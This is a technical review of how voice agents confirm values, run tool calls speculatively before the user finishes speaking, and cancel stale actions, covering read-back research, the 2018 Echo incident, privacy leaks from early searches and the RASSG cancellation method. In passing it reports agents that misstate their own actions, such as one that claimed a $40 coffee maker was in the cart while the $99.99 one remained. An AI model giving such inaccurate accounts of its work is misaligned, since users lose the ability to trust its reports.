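### Reading the values back

When the agent has all the values it needs but a mistake would have serious consequences, it can confirm them with a read-back. An explicit read-back repeats the critical values and waits for an answer, as in "Three hundred dollars to Marta on Friday. Shall I send it?" An implicit read-back includes those values in a statement, as in "I'll send Marta three hundred dollars on Friday", and the agent goes ahead unless the user objects.

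Air traffic control relies on explicit read-back between trained people. A pilot repeats the controller's instruction, and the controller listens for mistakes. In 1990s research on communication between pilots and control towers, Cardosi found errors in at most 1% of read-backs, but controllers left 40% of those errors uncorrected.

This gives a rough value of 0.6 for *s* in the calculation above. A user may do worse than a controller, who listens for errors as part of the job. But a user has only one request to check, while a controller may be handling many aircraft. Nobody seems to have measured how often users catch a voice agent's read-back errors.

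In 386 reports of read-back problems in aviation, common factors were similar call signs, heavy controller workload and pilots who accepted the clearance they had expected instead of the one they were given. Some of these causes also apply when an assistant reads back a user's instruction. "Marta" and "Maria" are as easy to confuse as two similar call signs, and a user who has just said "Marta" expects to hear it back, so they may not notice if the assistant says "Maria".

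Surgery has been slower to adopt read-backs. *Introducing standardized “readbacks” to improve patient safety in surgery* cites an analysis of claims in which, among harmful events involving a communication breakdown, about 85% were due to spoken communication and 4% to written. The figures are a good reason to check spoken instructions, but they don't show how many errors a read-back would catch.

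A spoken read-back can't expose an error that sounds the same as the right value. In one of Chen and colleagues' test sessions, a user spelled out the order number "P-O-9-9-9", and the agent looked up P0999, with a zero in place of the letter O. Many people say "oh" for zero, so the user could have agreed to the wrong number when it was read back. To avoid this, the agent would have to say "O as in Oscar" or show the number on a screen. If the contact list has two Sams, the agent needs to read back a surname.

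The timing of the user's "yes" matters too. When a user says something short like "okay" while the assistant is talking, *DuplexLedger* treats it as a sign that the user is listening, and a correct system takes no new information from it. If the assistant has said "Three hundred dollars to Marta" but not yet "on Friday", an "okay" at that point can't confirm the date.

Implicit read-back is quicker than explicit read-back, but it treats silence as agreement, even when the user is silent because they didn't hear. It also works only if the user has time to object before the system commits the action. It is probably enough for moving a calendar entry, which the user can move back, but a payment, a deletion or a non-refundable purchase calls for explicit read-back.

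### How an Echo took background talk for answers

An explicit question can still fail if the agent accepts the wrong speech as the answer. In 2018, an Amazon Echo smart speaker in Portland, Oregon, recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees. Amazon gave this explanation:

1. A word in the background conversation sounded like "Alexa" and woke the device.
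2. The device interpreted more of the conversation as a request to send a message.
3. It asked aloud, "To whom?", and matched the talk that followed to a name in the contact list.
4. It asked aloud whether that contact was right, and interpreted further talk as "right".

The couple weren't talking to the device, and neither of its questions checked for that, although the safeguards look good on paper. The device asked a specific question about the missing argument and confirmed the answer before acting. It would even have seemed to pass the test of information sufficiency, since the action, recipient and message all came from someone's speech.

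Amazon called the chain of events unlikely, but the four steps were not independent. Once the device had wrongly assumed that the couple were talking to it, their conversation kept supplying "answers", so one failure made the next more likely. If background talk passed for a valid response one time in ten at each step, all four steps would fail together only once in 10,000 times if they were independent, but more often if they were linked in this way. Checking who was speaking and to whom would have helped more than adding another yes-or-no question.

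*An Analysis of Dialogue Repair in Virtual Voice Assistants* (2023) found a simpler form of this problem in Google Assistant by answering its questions with "huh?", which normally means the person didn't hear. In four of ten English examples, the assistant took this as the answer and created a reminder, a calendar event, a shopping item or a list called "huh". When it needed a duration for a timer, it asked again. A duration has to contain a number, so "huh" clearly doesn't fit, whereas a reminder can have any title. Free-text arguments such as titles and messages therefore need an extra check that the reply makes sense as an answer.

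*Voice Agents* distinguishes whether speech was meant for the assistant from whether the speaker has finished. Recognizing speech meant for someone else is still hard for current systems. In one test, Chen and colleagues' final model resumed what it had been saying only 52% of the time when users turned to talk to someone else.

An assistant shouldn't ignore everyone but the original speaker, though. *Still Between Us?* (2026), which tests how voice assistants handle interruptions by third parties, lists several kinds that an assistant should use: those that correct the request, add a detail, point out that it isn't feasible or suggest a better way to do it. If a user asks for a table on Thursday and someone calls out "The recital's on Thursday", the agent has good reason to check the date, and it can do so without treating the remark as authorisation to book.

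For a high-stakes action, the agent could also require an answer that repeats a value, such as the name in "Yes, send it to Marta". Ordinary conversation is much less likely to contain such an answer than the word "right". If no clear answer comes, the agent should drop the request rather than keep listening for something that fits.

### Whether models ask too little or too much

Most of the recent evidence suggests that models ask too little. In Mangla's tests, described in the previous section, voice agents missed necessary precautions far more often than they took unnecessary ones. Laban and colleagues found a similar problem in text models in 2025. When they split complete instructions into pieces and gave the models one piece per turn, average performance was 39% lower than when the models received the whole instruction at once. The models often assumed the missing details, answered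 too early and then relied on that answer after the real details arrived. A voice agent that receives a request in fragments faces much the same conditions, but its early response may be an action, such as a purchase.

There is less evidence that voice agents ask too many questions. They do sometimes talk when they should act. Chen and colleagues found that one existing system spoke but made no tool call in 144 of 300 test sessions, though every request needed at least one. That count doesn't distinguish needless questions from promises the system didn't act on. In one session with their own model, a user asked for a coffee maker under $50 and said what to do if there wasn't one. The agent announced a plan but carried out none of it.

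To measure both mistakes, a test needs some requests that call for a question and others that don't. Without the second kind, a model could score well by questioning everything. *DuplexAct* (2026) makes this distinction for full-duplex models. If an interruption is ambiguous, the model should ask a relevant follow-up question before going on. If the user's aim is already clear and only a final detail, such as a date, remains, the model should respond as soon as the turn ends.

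### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish guidance on how their models should interpret what people want. OpenAI's first Model Spec, published in May 2024, called for models to ask rather than guess when a request was noticeably unclear and a user was there to answer. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around a short set of values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Under the new version, models should serve what people value and treat their instructions as usually the clearest signal of what that is. An instruction that breaks off at "I'll be" is a much weaker signal than a complete one.

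In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic says it wants its model Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to pay attention to the goals behind them. For the message to Sam, sending "I'll be" would be too literal, and sending "I'll be late, stuck in traffic" would be too liberal. On longer tasks, Anthropic wants Claude to avoid stopping needlessly for human input but to take special care with potentially destructive actions. It considers a pause for confirmation most likely to be worthwhile just before such an action.

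That agrees with the calculation for the expensive ticket, but neither company gives values for *p*, *L* or *q*. Developers who build voice agents on these models still have to decide, for each tool, which actions require asking the user first and what counts as an answer.

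## Preparing actions before the user has finished speaking

An agent that uses tools is already slow, and questions and read-backs add to the delay. According to Hooper, Kang and colleagues (2026) in *Speculative Interaction Agents*, a voice exchange feels natural when the delay is under one second, but reasoning and tool calls can add several seconds. In *Stream RAG*, Arora, Khan and colleagues (2025) measured the delays when a speech model has to search for an answer. Writing the query took a median of 0.59 seconds, getting the results 2.78 and composing the reply 2.52, so the user waited 5.90 seconds for the first sound. Without tools, the same model began its reply in 1.34 seconds.

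An agent can reduce delay by starting work while the user is still speaking. If a request takes ten seconds to say and the user names the destination in the third second, the agent has seven seconds to search for flights before the request ends. The risk is that the user changes the destination in the ninth second.

### How much time an early start can save

The saving depends on where in the sentence the deciding word falls. Galbraith (2026), in *When Does Streaming Tool Use Help?*, expresses the part of a tool's delay that fits behind the rest of the user's speech as:

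hidden time = min(*L*, (*n* − *t*) ÷ *r*)

Here *L* is the tool's delay, *n* the number of words in the request, *t* the word at which the search settles on the right result, and *r* the speaking rate in words per second. In the request "Find me flights to Boston on Friday, ideally leaving before noon, please," the search can start after "Friday", the seventh of twelve words. At three words per second, the user takes another 1.7 seconds to finish, which is long enough to hide all of a 0.6-second search but only part of a 2.78-second one. For a question such as "who makes the console called the PlayStation", none of the delay is hidden, because the deciding word comes last.

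Galbraith found that 73.9% of 1,371 questions from a standard test set left enough time to hide at least four-fifths of a 0.6-second delay. For most of these questions, though, "settled" meant only that the top search result had stopped changing, whether or not it contained the answer. The questions were also written text, fed in one word at a time, so the figure doesn't account for self-corrections.

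### Searching while the user speaks

Arora and colleagues built two versions of Stream RAG. In the fixed-interval version, the model writes a query after each block of audio and runs all the searches in parallel. When the user finishes, a checker looks for the earliest query that gives the same results as the final one (for web searches, the same top five pages). The agent uses those results and stops the later searches. In the model-triggered version, the model sends a new query only when the latest audio changes the search, and each new query cancels the previous one.

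The fixed-interval version cut the delay from tools by 10.7% and the model-triggered version cut it by 20.7%. Even the model-triggered version started its reply only 0.58 seconds sooner, because composing the reply took as long as before. On human recordings the tool delay fell more, by 53.4%, partly because silence at the end of the recordings gave the agent extra time to work.

A model can also fail to replace an early query that turns out to be wrong. When a user asked "Who founded Rare Beauty in 2019?", the model misinterpreted the opening, searched for "Red Bull founder" and sent no further query after hearing the rest. Its training had included only correct earlier queries, so it had never learned to replace a wrong one. Arora and colleagues put a wrong earlier query into 10% of the training examples, and accuracy on text answers rose from 36.5% to 39.8%. "Red Bull" was a mishearing,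 but a self-repair creates a similar problem, because the early query matched what the model had heard so far but no longer matches the request.

*Hiding Tool Latency in On-Device Cascaded Voice Agent through Speculative Execution* (Jung, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gain on a phone using simple rules. The agent checks the transcript after the first six words, after every five more, and at pauses longer than 300 ms, and it launches web searches for any topics it recognises. The median wait fell from 5.79 to 4.60 seconds. The gain depended on giving the search results to the language model before it chose a tool. When the agent searched early but let the model choose first, the median wait was slightly longer than with no early search.

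The team also tried 24 requests designed to mislead the system, with corrections, retractions and changes of topic. All 21 early searches were wasted. They used network traffic but couldn't change an alarm or a calendar entry, because the program launches only searches.

### Reasoning in four-second chunks

Many requests need several tool calls, with reasoning in between. *SHANKS* (Chiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) splits the user's speech into four-second chunks. While the user speaks the second chunk, the model reasons about the first and makes any tool calls it can. At the next boundary the reasoning stops, finished or not, and the model continues with the new chunk and its earlier reasoning. The model runs at least four seconds behind the user. A user would usually finish saying "Move the dentist to Monday, no, Tuesday" before the first chunk was complete, so SHANKS would gain nothing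 on that request.

The test used 500 spoken travel requests that lasted 18.7 seconds on average and needed about five calls each.

| Method | Needed calls made during speech | Requests with every call made | Tokens generated after speech ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the whole request | 0% | 63.2% | 313 |
| SHANKS | 56.9% | 35.2% | 54 |
| SHANKS, then a second pass on the whole request | 57.3% | 62.3% | 117 |

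SHANKS alone completed far fewer requests because it seldom retried failed calls. The combined method keeps the early calls that succeeded and passes them to a model that has heard the full request, which then makes the remaining calls. This recovers nearly all the lost accuracy and still leaves much less work to do after the user finishes speaking.

That result may overstate how well the method works. In the test, a call with the wrong arguments returned an error, so the method could pick out the correct calls by keeping those that succeeded. A live flight service would return New York flights even if the user had since switched to Boston, so a successful call could still be the wrong one. The test also returned tool results instantly, so the last column measures saved computation rather than saved time.

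### Holding changes back until a commit point

Stream RAG and SHANKS mostly look up information, but Hooper and colleagues also wanted their agent to handle requests that change data. They label each tool by hand according to whether it only reads data or can change it. Read-only tools may run at once, while the system holds any call that would change data. The model receives the transcript a few words at a time and numbers each call so it can revise the call later. Suppose a user says, "Find the cheapest Friday flight to New York and book it, no, Boston." The agent could start searching for New York flights while the user is still speaking, hold the booking, and revise the search after hearing "Boston."

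| Latest words | Call 1: search | Call 2: book the cheapest result |
|---|---|---|
| "Find the cheapest Friday flight to New York" | Runs with New York | |
| "and book it" | Still running | Drafted and held |
| "no, Boston" | Reissued as call 1 with Boston | Cancelled, because it depended on the old call 1, then drafted again |
| End of the request | Returns Boston flights | Runs once the search is done |

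The model drops a call entirely by writing "REMOVE" and the call's number. The system throws away the results of an outdated search if they haven't yet reached the model. If they have, the model has to ignore them itself.

Held calls start at the commit point, when the last piece of the user's request has arrived and the model has either paused or issued a call with a higher number than any so far. The system takes the pause or the new call to mean that the model has finished revising. Hooper and colleagues borrowed the idea from computer processors, which hold writes to memory in a buffer until the instruction commits.

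This protects the traveller well if the correction arrives within the turn, but the first condition is still only an endpoint, so if the turn detector fires in the pause after "and book it", the system can meet both conditions and buy the New York ticket. The second condition is a guess about the model's behaviour, since the model could issue call 3 for a hotel before correcting call 2.

A developer can set the commit point later. *Voice Agents* describes a workflow from the vendor Yuma Voice AI in which the agent looks up the caller's order, then gets spoken confirmation before it changes an address, cancels the order or issues a refund. The account comes from the vendor, so it doesn't show how well this works. But the design suits an early start, since the agent can search while the user speaks and have the price ready when it reads the request back.

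Hooper and colleagues report speedups of 1.3 to 2.2 times on two standard tests, with small losses in accuracy. They also recorded 177 spontaneous spoken requests containing fillers, clarifications and changes of mind.

| Model and test | Delay when waiting | Delay with early start | Accuracy when waiting | Accuracy with early start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Realtime, search questions | 4.5 s | 3.6 s | 71.6% | 71.0% |
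| OpenAI Realtime, assistant tasks | 7.6 s | 4.4 s | 54.9% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, search questions | 2.7 s | 1.2 s | 68.6% | 67.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, assistant tasks | 4.1 s | 2.5 s | 65.6% | 62.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, search questions | 2.3 s | 1.1 s | 70.4% | 68.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, assistant tasks | 5.0 s | 2.5 s | 66.8% | 65.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, spontaneous speech | 9.3 s | 14.3 s | 22.0% | 13.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, spontaneous speech | 5.6 s | 9.3 s | 19.2% | 15.3% |

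On spontaneous speech, starting early made both models slower and less accurate, partly because they kept repeating actions. The delays in those two rows are averages over only ten requests, and the models are small, so a stronger one might cope. Still, these are the only rows in which users correct themselves as real users do.

### Letting preparation finish and checking it afterwards

Frequent updates can interrupt a tool call before the model has finished writing it. SHANKS can cut a call off at a chunk boundary, and the system that Hooper and colleagues built interrupts the model whenever new words arrive. *Heartbeat Thinking* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by starting a fresh run of its model, the Thinker, every half second, with at most two runs at a time, and letting each one finish. Every run reads the latest transcript and a shared record of earlier reasoning and tool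 results, so a later run can build on a search that an earlier one began.

When the system detects that the user has finished speaking, it cancels any unfinished calls. A second model, the Responder, receives the full request and the completed results. It checks the results against the request, reuses those that still fit and makes any missing calls.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on the 100 recordings of disfluent requests in Full-Duplex-Bench-v3. The last three systems in the table wait for the user to finish.

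| System | First correct call, relative to end of speech | Delay before final response | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat | 4.37 s before | 4.39 s | 65% |
| SHANKS-style chunks | 2.74 s before | 6.90 s | 57% |
| Pipecat | 2.45 s after | 8.08 s | 63% |
| LiveKit | 3.52 s after | 8.52 s | 67% |
| Speech-to-Speech | 2.72 s after | 8.39 s | 75% |

Heartbeat is clearly the fastest, and it completes more tasks than the chunked design. But it completed 10 percentage points fewer tasks than the best system that waited for the user to finish speaking. With two other models as the Responder, it trailed the best waiting system by 14 and 3 points.

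In 70.6% of the recordings where users explicitly revised a request, the Thinker issued a corrected call before they stopped speaking. However, in 4.0% of all recordings, the final answer relied on wrong or outdated results even though the agent had also made the right call.

In one case, a user wanted a coffee maker for under $50. Before hearing the full budget, the Thinker put a $99.99 model in the cart. It then found one for $40, and in the final answer the system claimed that the cheaper machine was in the cart but gave the total as $99.99. The Responder can disregard an outdated search result, but ignoring a cart action leaves the item in the cart. Hooper and colleagues' rule would have delayed the cart call.

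### Where the line between reading and writing fails

Whether to start early, like whether to wait for the endpoint, depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If one request in eight contains a corrected detail, an early call is worthwhile on average as long as a wrong call does less than seven times as much harm as a right one does good. This easily justifies searching for flights early, but not buying a ticket. Whether a tool reads or changes data gives a quick but sometimes wrong estimate of the harm a wrong call would do.

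Some writes are easy to discard. Saving an unsent email draft changes stored data, but the agent can delete the draft before anyone sees it. In *SPECMEM*, Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore allow a call to run early if it only reads, if the system can buffer its effects, or if a later action can compensate for them. They point out that it isn't enough for a call to be safe to repeat. Deleting a file twice has the same result as deleting it once, but if it's the wrong file, it is still lost.

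In a simulation by Song and colleagues, letting an agent make riskier calls early only when it was confident enough reduced wrong actions but did not eliminate them. The simulation covered tools that move money, delete data or send messages, and used the user's last call to the same tool as the draft. In streams of 400 calls, running every draft caused an average of 124 wrong irreversible actions. Requiring a similarity score of at least 0.7 between the old request and the new one reduced that to 40, including some of the most serious kind. Holding all irreversible calls reduced it to zero but delayed about 41 correct ones.

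The threshold fails because a wrong draft can look almost exactly like a right one. In separate tests on real tool calls, some wrong drafts came from requests with a similarity of 0.9995. A spoken equivalent would be "Send Maria two hundred" and "Send Marta two hundred." The simulation did not include speech, but a user's correction makes the problem worse, because a score computed before the user says "no" can't account for the correction.

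Some reads do harm. A service may charge for each lookup, and opening a message can mark it as read. Searches also reveal to outsiders what the user is thinking about. *Ghost Tool Calls* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks about the penalty for ending a lease early. An agent that works ahead might also look up eviction law and personal loan rates. The user never sees those searches, but the companies that received them have a record suggesting financial trouble.

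Mohammadi and colleagues measured the leak by asking a language model to guess a sensitive fact about the user from the calls that outside services had received. On 30 hand-written tasks, the model guessed correctly 44% of the time when the agent made only the calls it needed, and 97% when the agent also made calls early. Restricting early calls to read-only tools made no difference, because the fact was revealed by searches, which are read-only. Rewording sensitive queries in general terms lowered the rate to 53%, and answering them from a local source lowered it to 42%.

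Their agent guessed a median of eight candidate calls per task, and more than four-fifths of its early calls went unused. A voice agent that searches only for what the user has said would reveal less, but a self-repair can still expose something. If someone says "Find me a divorce lawyer, no, a tax lawyer", an agent that searched at the first noun has already sent the divorce query, and the correction comes too late to stop it. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (2026) notes that even ordinary calls carry locations, travel plans and dates to the services that receive them.

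### How far each action may go

When deciding whether a tool call can run early, it is better to ask who learns of the call and whether the agent can completely undo it than to ask whether the tool reads or writes. The table applies these two questions, along with the read-back rules from the previous section. It is a recommendation drawn from these studies, and nobody has tested it as a whole. Anything that runs early also needs a rule for withdrawing it, such as the one in *RASSG*.

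| Action | Example | Before the endpoint | Before it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and filling in arguments | Working out which Sam the user means | Do it freely | Nothing more |
| Lookup in the user's own data | Checking the calendar for a clash | Run | Nothing more |
| Ordinary outside search | Flights to Boston on Friday | Run, and discard the results if the user corrects the request | Check the results against the full request |
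| Revealing or paid search | Divorce lawyers, a credit check | Prepare the query, or use a local source | Wait for the endpoint |
| Private draft | An unsent email | Create it, and delete it if the user changes course | Ask before sending |
| Change the user can reverse | Moving a calendar entry, adding to a cart | Prepare and hold | Endpoint and implicit read-back |
| Change nobody can simply withdraw | A payment, a deletion, a non-refundable ticket | Prepare and hold | Explicit read-back and a clear answer |

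## Cancelling a prepared action when the user changes course

An agent can withdraw a held action by deleting the draft, because nothing has happened outside the agent yet. A tool call that is already running is harder to withdraw. If the user says "no, Boston" while an airline is processing the New York booking, the agent has to change the call, stop it or let it finish. It may have only a second or two to cancel.

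### What each kind of revision requires

Suppose the user says "Find the cheapest Friday flight to New York and book it." The agent has started the search and drafted the booking when the user speaks again.

| The user adds | Kind of revision | Running search | Booking that depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait" | Pause | Let it finish | Hold |
| "No, Boston" | Replace a value | Run it again for Boston | Cancel, then draft again from the new results |
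| "Before noon" | Add a condition | Keep the results and filter them | Draft again if the chosen flight leaves later |
| "Forget it" | Abandon | Cancel and discard the results | Cancel |

*When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), a study of agents that carry out tasks on websites, similarly divides interruptions into additions, revisions and retractions. The interruptions in its tests never invalidate the progress an agent has already made. The tests therefore cover changes like "before noon", which leaves the New York results useful, but not changes like "no, Boston", which makes them useless.

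The study has no counterpart to "wait", which is common in speech because people often say it before they know what they want instead. An agent usually can't pause a call that an outside service is processing, so it has to either let the call continue or cancel it. It can let a search continue. If a booking has already started, the agent can let it run while it can still be cancelled, then cancel at the last moment if the user hasn't said what they want.

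If a user says "forget it" while an agent is preparing to book a trip, they could mean the whole trip or only the booking. The agent should cancel the pending booking at once, because that is the action that could do harm, and can find out afterwards whether the user still wants the trip. If a user who asked for New York says "maybe Boston", the change is still tentative, so the agent can search for both cities and wait to book.

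To cancel dependent calls, the agent needs a record of which call depends on which. Hooper and colleagues store the calls as a graph, so removing a search also removes any booking that was waiting for its result. Their system adds a cancellation notice to the model's context so the model doesn't wait for a result that will never arrive. It also lists the active calls again whenever the model issues a call or the user says more. The idea is older than language models. According to *Voice Agents*, early incremental dialogue systems linked their partial interpretations so that a correction to one could spread to the modules that relied on it.

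A graph can miss dependencies. If the model has copied the departure time into a message to Sam as ordinary text, the graph may not link that message to the flight search. The agent could then cancel the booking and still send Sam the departure time.

### Why stopping the speech shouldn't settle the action

When a user talks over the agent, the agent has to decide separately whether to stop speaking and whether to stop acting.

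| What the user says during a booking | Agent's speech | Booking |
|---|---|---|
| "Mm-hm" | Continue | Continue |
| "What time is it in New York?" | Stop, then answer | Continue |
| "No, Boston" | Stop | Change or cancel |
| "Don't book it, but go on" | Continue | Cancel |

Voice platforms handle the question about the time in very different ways. Google Cloud's *Asynchronous function calling with Gemini Live API* uses almost the same example, in which a user asks for the 2:00 pm flight to New York and then asks what time it is there. The model answers while the booking continues, because tool execution doesn't depend on the turns of the conversation.

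Pipecat, a framework for building voice agents, cancels running tool calls whenever the user interrupts the agent, unless the developer has chosen otherwise for that tool. Under this default, described in Pipecat's guide *Function calling*, the same question would cancel the booking if it interrupted the agent.

LiveKit's *Function tools* describes a third default, in which an interruption removes the tool call from the conversation history and discards its result, but the tool's code keeps running. This wastes only a little computation for a weather lookup, but a ticket booking may go through with no record of it in the conversation history. If the user then asks "Did you book it?", the model could wrongly answer no, or book a second ticket. LiveKit advises developers to block interruptions for irreversible actions.

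These platforms record what the agent said more carefully than what it did. Pipecat keeps only the words it played before the user interrupted. OpenAI's *Realtime conversations* describes removing the unplayed part of an interrupted reply so that the model has a record of where it stopped. An agent needs an equally accurate record of its actions, including any that finished after the interruption.

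In OpenAI's design, the user's speech cancels the model's response, but the developer's own code runs the functions. Cancelling the response therefore doesn't affect a payment that this code has already sent. The developer has to make the user's speech cancel the action too, and should do so only when that speech changes the request.

### How RASSG decides when to cancel

Repair-Aware Semantic Survival Gating (RASSG), a method from October 2026, treats launching a call and continuing it as separate decisions. It treats each value of an argument as a new version of the action. A version causes stale execution if it doesn't match what the user finally wants and is still running when it becomes irreversible.

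The method works as follows:

1. A speech recogniser produces a new transcript of the request so far every 960 ms, and a parser extracts the argument, such as "3 pm".
2. RASSG launches the call when three transcripts in a row give the same value.
3. While the call runs, a small neural network estimates the probability *p* that the value will not stand.
4. If the parser finds a new value, RASSG updates the running call.
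5. If the value hasn't changed, RASSG waits until the last check at which a cancellation would still work, then decides whether to cancel.

Three matching transcripts, spanning about 1.9 seconds, are good evidence that the recogniser has settled on "3 pm", but the user can still say "no, four". The network therefore estimates *p* from the recogniser's confidence, the values parsed so far, the words, the pauses and how long the current value has lasted. It divides the probability among these outcomes: a correction is under way, one will come in one of eight future intervals or later, a wrong value will remain until the end, or the value is right and will last. *p* is the total for all but the last outcome, so it covers recognition errors as well as changes of mind.

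Because *p* can rise as soon as the user says "no", RASSG can cancel the prepared action before the user gives the new value. A system that waits for the new value, such as "four", may receive it too late to cancel.

### Working out the last moment

RASSG calculates the time at which a version becomes irreversible with this formula:

*b* = min{*c* + *w*, max(*c*, *s* + *ℓ*)}

Here *c* is when the current version started, *w* is how long the service allows cancellation, *s* is when work on the action began, and *ℓ* is how long the tool takes. The deadline is when the cancellation window ends or the action completes, whichever comes first.

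Suppose a scheduling tool takes 6 seconds to run and can be cancelled during the first 4. RASSG launches it with "3 pm" at second 2, so the cancellation window closes at second 6 and the tool finishes at second 8. The deadline is the earlier of the two, min{6, 8}, or second 6. The table compares this launch with two ways of handling "4 pm" at second 5.

| Call | *c* | *s* | Irreversible at | Finished at |
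|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original call with "3 pm" | 2 s | 2 s | 6 s | 8 s |
| Same call, updated to "4 pm" | 5 s | 2 s | 8 s | 8 s |
| Fresh call with "4 pm" | 5 s | 5 s | 9 s | 11 s |

Updating the original call keeps the three seconds of work already done, so it finishes three seconds sooner than a fresh call. This works only if the earlier work is still valid. If the user moves a meeting from 3 pm to 4 pm, the assistant can stay signed in to the calendar but has to check again who is free.

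If no new value arrives, RASSG must still either cancel the original call or let it finish. In the tests, the controller checked every 320 ms and a cancellation took 20 ms to take effect, so the last useful check falls between seconds 5.66 and 5.98. RASSG lets the call run until then because a new value might arrive and the work could be reused. Waiting is risky because new transcripts arrive only every 960 ms, so a "no" spoken at second 5.5 could reach the controller too late to cancel the call.

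### The cancellation rule

At the last check, RASSG cancels if:

*C*_stale × *p* > *C*_cancel + *β* × *g* × (1 − *p*)

*C*_stale is the loss from acting on the wrong value, *C*_cancel the loss from cancelling, *β* the loss per second of delay, and *g* the number of seconds of reusable progress. The left side is the expected loss from continuing, and the right side is *C*_cancel plus the work thrown away if the value was right.

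In the scheduling example, *g* is about 4 seconds at the last check. With *C*_cancel = 1, *β* = 0.5 and *C*_stale = 10, the rule becomes:

10*p* > 1 + 2(1 − *p*)

12*p* > 3

*p* > 0.25

So RASSG cancels if the chance that "3 pm" will not stand is above 25%. If the penalty for a stale execution is only 2, the same steps give 4*p* > 3, and the threshold rises to 75%. In general, the threshold is (*C*_cancel + *βg*) ÷ (*C*_stale + *βg*).

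| Cost of stale execution | Threshold with no progress | Threshold with 4 s of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Progress on the action matters a good deal when a mistake would be minor and hardly at all when it would be serious. The last row also shows why it makes little sense to start buying a non-refundable ticket early. An agent that knew only that about one request in eight contains a corrected detail would set *p* at roughly 0.12 and cancel nearly every purchase at the last moment.

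### What active cancellation achieved

ReCAST, a test set built by RASSG's developers, contains synthetic speech in which users correct times, amounts, locations and contacts. The main comparison used 1,200 recordings with a correction still to come. Delays are measured from the moment the user finishes saying the final value, and only for runs that ended with the right action.

| Method | Stale execution | Mean delay |
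|---|---|---|
| Wait for the endpoint | 0.58% | 8.68 s |
| Launch after two matching transcripts | 50.00% | 3.95 s |
| Launch at 95% confidence | 21.08% | 5.63 s |
| Adapted Stream RAG | 50.00% | 5.31 s |
| Adapted Speculative Tool Calling | 50.00% | 3.48 s |
| RASSG without active cancellation | 49.92% | 4.43 s |
| RASSG | 3.15% | 3.68 s |

RASSG reduced stale execution from 49.92% to 3.15% by adding cancellation, without changing how it launched calls. It was also five seconds faster than waiting for the endpoint. Three of the rival scores are exactly 50.00%, probably because of how the test spaces its corrections. Hooper and colleagues' Speculative Tool Calling normally holds any call that changes data. In this test, that would have meant waiting for the endpoint, so the comparison covers only its eager mode.

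Cancelling calls made RASSG faster as well as safer, even though it discards work. Without active cancellation, the corrected value arrived after the deadline in 14,304 of 28,800 simulated runs, and the system had to start again from nothing. With active cancellation, that happened in only 834 runs, because withdrawing and relaunching a call opens a new cancellation window, so more corrections arrive in time to reuse existing work. Active cancellation prevented stale execution in 13,470 runs and introduced it in none.

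The developers also changed one part of the design at a time.

| Version | Stale execution | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|
| Launch after one transcript | 28.78% | 3.04 s |
| Launch after two matching transcripts | 16.86% | 3.27 s |
| Launch after three (standard RASSG) | 3.15% | 3.68 s |
| Launch after four | 0.88% | 4.45 s |
| Launch after three, without reusing progress | 3.06% | 4.51 s |

Reusing progress saves 0.83 seconds and has almost no effect on safety. The slightly lower rate without reuse comes from a single recording, in which a restarted call had a later deadline, as in the scheduling example.

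Whether to wait for a fourth transcript depends on the action. Waiting adds 0.77 seconds and lowers the stale execution rate by 2.27 percentage points, so in requests with a correction it is worthwhile if a stale execution is worse for the user than about 34 seconds of waiting. If only one request in eight contains a correction, and the delays are otherwise similar, that threshold rises to about four and a half minutes. A wrong flight takes longer than that to sort out, while the user can delete a wrong calendar entry in less time.

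Waiting for the endpoint takes five seconds longer than RASSG and removes another 2.57 points. By the same calculation, waiting is worthwhile if a mistake is worse for the user than losing about 26 minutes, as buying the wrong non-refundable ticket probably is. RASSG therefore seems best suited to actions that are annoying but not ruinous to get wrong.

### Where the results may not hold

ReCAST's speech is synthetic, and its tools are simulations with fixed running times and cancellation windows. A real airline may not publish a cancellation window, or may take much longer than 20 ms to acknowledge a request. If the acknowledgement in the scheduling example took one second, the last useful check would come before second 5. An agent that still assumed 20 ms would send its cancellation almost a second too late.

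On the 100 human recordings in Full-Duplex-Bench-v3, RASSG's stale execution rate was 57%. The developers also tested it on 2,145 spoken queries with corrections from another dataset, Audio2Tool.

| Measure of stale execution | Full-Duplex-Bench-v3 | Audio2Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the endpoint | 40.00% | 52.73% |
| Launch after two matching transcripts | 65.00% | 62.91% |
| RASSG | 57.00% | 54.65% |
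| Launch after two, final parse correct | 50.00% | 20.10% |
| RASSG, final parse correct | 32.14% | 3.33% |

Most of these failures came from the parser, a small language model that turned the transcripts into tool calls. In 70% of RASSG's stale executions on the human recordings, the parser still had the wrong values after the user had finished, so waiting for the endpoint failed too. No cancellation rule can fix these cases, because the agent never receives the right values.

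Even when the parser ended up with the right values, RASSG let a wrong version take effect in about a third of the human recordings, roughly ten times its rate on ReCAST. It still did better than launching after two matching transcripts. Its successful actions came an average of 11 seconds after the recording ended, which is too slow for conversation. That delay includes recognition and parsing time. A faster and more accurate parser would probably reduce both the delay and the rate at which wrong versions take effect.

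The launch rule could also let RASSG restart an action the user has just halted. After a cancellation, RASSG can launch again once three transcripts agree, and it can launch any value it has when the final transcript arrives. If a user says "Schedule it for three, no, wait" and then falls silent, the parser may keep returning "3 pm", and nothing in the published rule would stop RASSG from launching the action again. An agent for real users would need to remember the "wait" and launch again only after a new value or a clear go-ahead.

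### What voice platforms offer developers

The commercial platforms use simpler rules than RASSG. Some hold a call until the turn ends, some cancel it when the user speaks, and some prevent the user from interrupting it.

Deepgram, which provides speech recognition and hosted voice agents, has its agent start working before the user's turn is confirmed. Deepgram's *Speculative replies & turn confirmation* explains that the agent waits for confirmation before speaking but not before calling functions, because most functions only read data. Developers can set `defer_until_eot` on a function to hold it until the turn ends. The setting, which Deepgram announced in September 2026 in *Hold a function call until the user's turn is confirmed*, is off by default.

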